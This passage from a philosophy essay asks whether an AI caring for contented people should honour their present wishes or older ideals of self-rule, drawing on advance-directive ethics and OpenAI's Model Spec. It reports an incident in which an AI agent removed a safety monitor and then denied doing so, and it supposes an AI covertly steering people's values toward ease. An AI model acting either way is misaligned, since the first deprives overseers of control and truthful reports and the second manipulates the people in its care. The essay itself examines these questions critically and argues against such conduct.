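It is hard to tell from people's choices alone why those choices change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The study analyzed answers from 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 pairs, six of which came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

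As the sessions went on, some participants seemed to take fewer facts about the patients into account. Others changed how they decided in ways that looked random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention, but they found that it is hard to tell the two apart from records of choices. We can't learn from two weeks of judgments about strangers how a society's ideals change over a century, but telling these changes apart would probably be even harder for an AI in charge of a society. If people pick games over politics every evening, they may have thought about self-rule and rejected it, or they may have forgotten that it was an option.

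Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how an AI influences people's values, as well as how well it satisfies them. They want people's values to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection as they develop, and they want the process to leave people more capable under uncertainty. They also argue that no system is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. If they are right, no AI could follow the example's hands-off policy perfectly. An AI that cooks every meal influences whether people learn to cook, even if it never mentions cooking.

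Their conditions would rule out secretly making people placid, but they settle less clearly whether a slow drift is acceptable. Each generation might reflect on a slightly easier life and endorse it, yet after ten generations people could be living in a way the first generation would have found contemptible. Someone has to decide whether endorsement at every step is enough or whether the whole path needs approval from the first generation, which is no longer there to give it.

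In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest avoiding the choice between earlier and later preferences by aligning an AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards, and they prefer many AI systems with different roles to a single one that serves humanity's combined preferences. In roughly the same way, a nurse's role gives her duties to Margo that depend neither on the directive nor on what Margo asks for that morning.

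This is a sensible approach to ordinary services. An AI that teaches children could have a duty to prepare them to manage without it, whatever they feel like on a given day. But the standards need occasional revision, and contented people might revise them to suit a contented life. Deciding who may revise the standards would then raise the same choice between earlier and later wishes.

### OpenAI's instructions to its models

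In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. As Constantin (2026) puts it in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, a model should grasp what people actually want and not just follow their words.

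Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an AI should not overrule contented people for the sake of some deeper ideal. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself what a person's "real" wishes are or "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help her reconsider, for instance before she sends an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

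This resembles Dworkin's requirement of an actual decision but is stricter than Carter's method, in which a surrogate reflects on the patient's behalf. The difference makes sense because the Spec is mostly about users who can reflect for themselves. The stricter requirement would be little help to someone caring for Margo, who can no longer do this.

OpenAI gives its models a narrower job than caring for humanity. Its *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models used OpenAI's view of the social good to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

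OpenAI's Model Spec includes human agency among its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It usually fits with faithfulness to what people intend, which OpenAI treats as the foundational value, but the two conflict if people intend to stop choosing. Suppose a town asks an AI to run its council, schools and budget, and to stop sending reports that nobody reads. Complying will probably weaken the town's ability to govern itself. Constantin reports that users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules, so contented people might be able to turn off some of the encouragement to act for themselves.

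Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. The town is a difficult case. A reasonable reading of the Spec is that the model should explain what the town stands to lose, suggest keeping a few people trained to take over, and then do as the town asks. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

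### Competent people who signed nothing

Dworkin gave a patient's earlier values authority over her care only after she lost the general competence to run her life. Contentment does not show that someone has lost that competence. A woman who gives up a law career to grow tomatoes and play cards is exercising her autonomy, and her old ambitions don't bind her. If the people under the AI's care are still competent, even Dworkin, the most prominent defender of Margo's directive, would favor following their current wishes.

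Most of the other positions agree, as the table shows by extending them to an AI:

| Position | If people can still understand the old ideals | If people who once held the ideals can no longer understand them |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Follow their present choices | The old ideals still help determine what is good for them, and any actual past decision binds |
| Dresser | Serve their present interests | Serve their present interests |
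| Hawkins | Serve what they can appreciate, using the old ideals as hints | Serve what they can appreciate, using the old ideals as hints |
| Jaworska | Follow their present values | Follow the values they still have and help them act on them |
| Franklin-Hall | Follow their present values | Count both the old ideals and the present values |
| Shiffrin | Respect their present choices | Give weight to their present choices |

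The dispute about Margo therefore mostly disappears when people are competent. What counts as losing competence matters a great deal, and an AI that wanted to overrule people would have a motive to set the standard for competence high. Losing the skill to run a power grid would not be enough, since most people today can't run one either. Showing that people had lost competence in Dworkin's sense would require evidence that they could no longer think about how their lives were going, or could not see why anyone had ever wanted more than comfort.

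That could happen gradually, since children who never had to make a difficult choice might grow up unable to make one. But a survey finding that 95 percent of people are satisfied would not be evidence that this had happened, just as Margo's cheerfulness is not what makes her incompetent.

Humanity has also never signed an advance directive. The nearest equivalents are constitutions, declarations of rights, and the books and speeches in which people praised independence. The people who praised independence were not deciding that an AI should withhold comfort from their descendants. An AI that relied on their praise would reason like the family in *In re Spring*, who inferred that a man would refuse treatment from the way he used to live. On Dworkin's view, these old ideals could only be evidence about people's interests.

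Suppose people do write a directive, and 70 percent of the world votes in 2040 for a charter that forbids AI to take over any government, even if later generations are happy and beg it to. The voters foresaw the circumstances, as Dworkin requires. But they can change their minds while they remain competent, as the frightened Jehovah's Witness can when he asks for blood. The 30 percent who voted against the charter never made the decision, so it can't bind them as an exercise of their own autonomy. The charter may still have the ordinary authority of a law, which people can repeal.

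### Later generations are other people

The identity objection is weak in Margo's case, because she is very probably the woman who signed the directive, but it is plainly correct when a vote held in 2040 is applied to a person born in 2150, who was not one of the voters. People who died a century ago cannot exercise autonomy by controlling the lives of people they never met.

A society could move from ambition to ease without any individual changing much. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values depend on the conditions they experience early in life, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. In such a change, the people who admired achievement keep admiring it until they die, and nobody changes her mind or loses a value as Margo did.

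Dworkin's argument about the patient's good also fails, because someone who has enjoyed ease from birth, and never wanted anything else, has no earlier, different life for that ease to spoil. A defender of the old ideals could answer that humanity as a whole has a story, and that a future of card games would be a poor ending to it. But Dworkin's endorsement thesis requires the value of a life to come from the person living it, and humanity has no single point of view from which to endorse anything, since many people in every century would have chosen the card games.

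The dead may have some claims. Someone who devoted her life to a scientific project or to her country's independence arguably has an interest in what becomes of it, much as the sailor has an interest in his boat. An AI could honor many such interests with few resources by keeping libraries open, maintaining records and teaching history. If Hawkins is right that the living have much stronger claims than the dead, these interests would not justify making anyone's life noticeably worse.

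The generation that lives through the change is more like Margo. An engineer who loved her work might hand it over to an AI at fifty and, at seventy, spend her days playing games. She is the same person throughout, so her old values can matter to what is good for her. But if she can explain what she liked about engineering and why she no longer misses it, then under the Revision Model she has revised her values. Her case raises Margo's problem only if she can no longer understand her old love of engineering.

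### A carer who caused the change

Margo's nursing home did not cause her Alzheimer's disease. But the managers of another home might find that residents who care only about sweets cost less to look after, and secretly drug residents to make them that way. A resident's pleasure in sweets would be real, and it would be a reason to treat her if she caught pneumonia. But the managers could not defend the drug by pointing out how happy she was, because they had used the drug to produce that happiness.

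An AI that had steered people toward ease would be in the managers' position. This is a serious objection to the final-reward rule, because the rule lets the AI create the judges who will approve of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a common method of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers after seeing them, resembles this rule and may encourage flattery. They add that companies build AI systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being, so the incentive to make people easier to please could be stronger than in their examples.

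Changing what people value is not always wrong. Teachers and therapists do it, and a good tutor may leave a student with a lasting love of chemistry. The tutor works openly, gives reasons the student can question, and would accept it if she preferred history. Those features matter more than whether the tutor influenced her, and they fit Kanwal and Tran's conditions.

An AI's own account of whether it met those conditions would not be enough. Constantin mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec came out, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The incident involved a company's own systems, not the shaping of a society's values, but it shows why people would need other ways to check what their carer had done to them.

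What the AI should do after it has weakened people's ambition is a separate question. Reviving their ambition against their will would influence the same people a second time without their asking. If the managers of the nursing home repented, most of us would want them to stop the drug and tell the residents what had happened. We would be more hesitant about reversing a resident's new tastes if they had become permanent and the only remedy were another secret drug. The AI's responsibility for the change gives it a strong reason not to cause it in the first place, and a good reason to confess afterward and offer to reverse it. That responsibility is a much weaker reason to force the reversal on people.

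### Asking people and restoring what they lost

Margo's doctors can't explain the directive to her and ask whether she still agrees, but an AI can do this with competent people in its care. It could describe how their ancestors lived and why they valued it, and let them try living that way. A town might run its own affairs for two years, with the AI standing by, and then vote on whether to continue. The vote would be much better evidence than old books or present contentment, because the voters would have experienced both ways of life.

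The AI would need to be careful about how it asked. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that the preferences people express depend on how a question is worded. For example, people are more likely to favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the probabilities are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it. A town that had just voted for self-rule or for ease might like its choice partly because it had made it. Asking in several ways, at different times and through different people, would reduce these effects but probably not remove them.

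If people had lost the ability to understand the old ideals, the AI might be able to restore that ability. If doctors had Hershenov's imagined cure for Alzheimer's disease, few people would withhold it from Margo just because she was enjoying her painting. Here the comparison gives the most support to overriding present contentment. But restoring people's ability to understand their old values need not restore the values themselves. A cured Margo could read her directive and tear it up. Similarly, an AI could teach people to think about how they wanted to live without making them want to live as their ancestors did.

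Some people would refuse the lessons. On almost any of these views, a competent adult may refuse if she knows what she is turning down. A child can't make that decision, and adults already send children to school without asking them. The hardest case is adults who have lost the ability to make it. Whether to teach them should depend on how likely the teaching is to work and how unhappy it would make them. The same considerations would apply to a frightened patient who needed a painful cure.

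The stakes also differ. Following Margo's directive would kill her, which is the main reason for resisting it. Following humanity's old ideals might make people somewhat less comfortable and take up several hours of their week, and they could change their minds later. Someone who would give Margo the antibiotics can therefore think, without contradiction, that an AI should keep people somewhat less comfortable so that they can still govern themselves.

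This suggests that a defender of the old ideals should argue that self-rule protects people whether or not they enjoy it, as a vaccination protects a child who dislikes needles. People who can no longer manage without their carer can't correct its mistakes, replace it if someone corrupts it, or even tell whether it is serving them well. This argument doesn't depend on obeying the dead, and it may persuade contented people themselves. It supports self-rule much better than it supports achievement, though, since people can keep the ability to govern themselves without writing symphonies.

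Those who side with present wishes can point out that the old ideals may have been suited to hardship. People admired hard work partly because they would have gone hungry without it, and once that need is gone, there may be no good reason to keep admiring it. Earlier generations also cherished ideals that few people now want back, such as avenging insults to their honor. And an AI allowed to overrule competent people for the sake of their ancestors' values would have to interpret those values itself, and nobody alive could tell it that it had misunderstood them.

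Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Competent people's present wishes should settle whether they spend their days on mathematics or card games. Those wishes are a less reliable guide to whether the AI may let people's ability to choose decline, since people who have never used that ability may not notice the decline.
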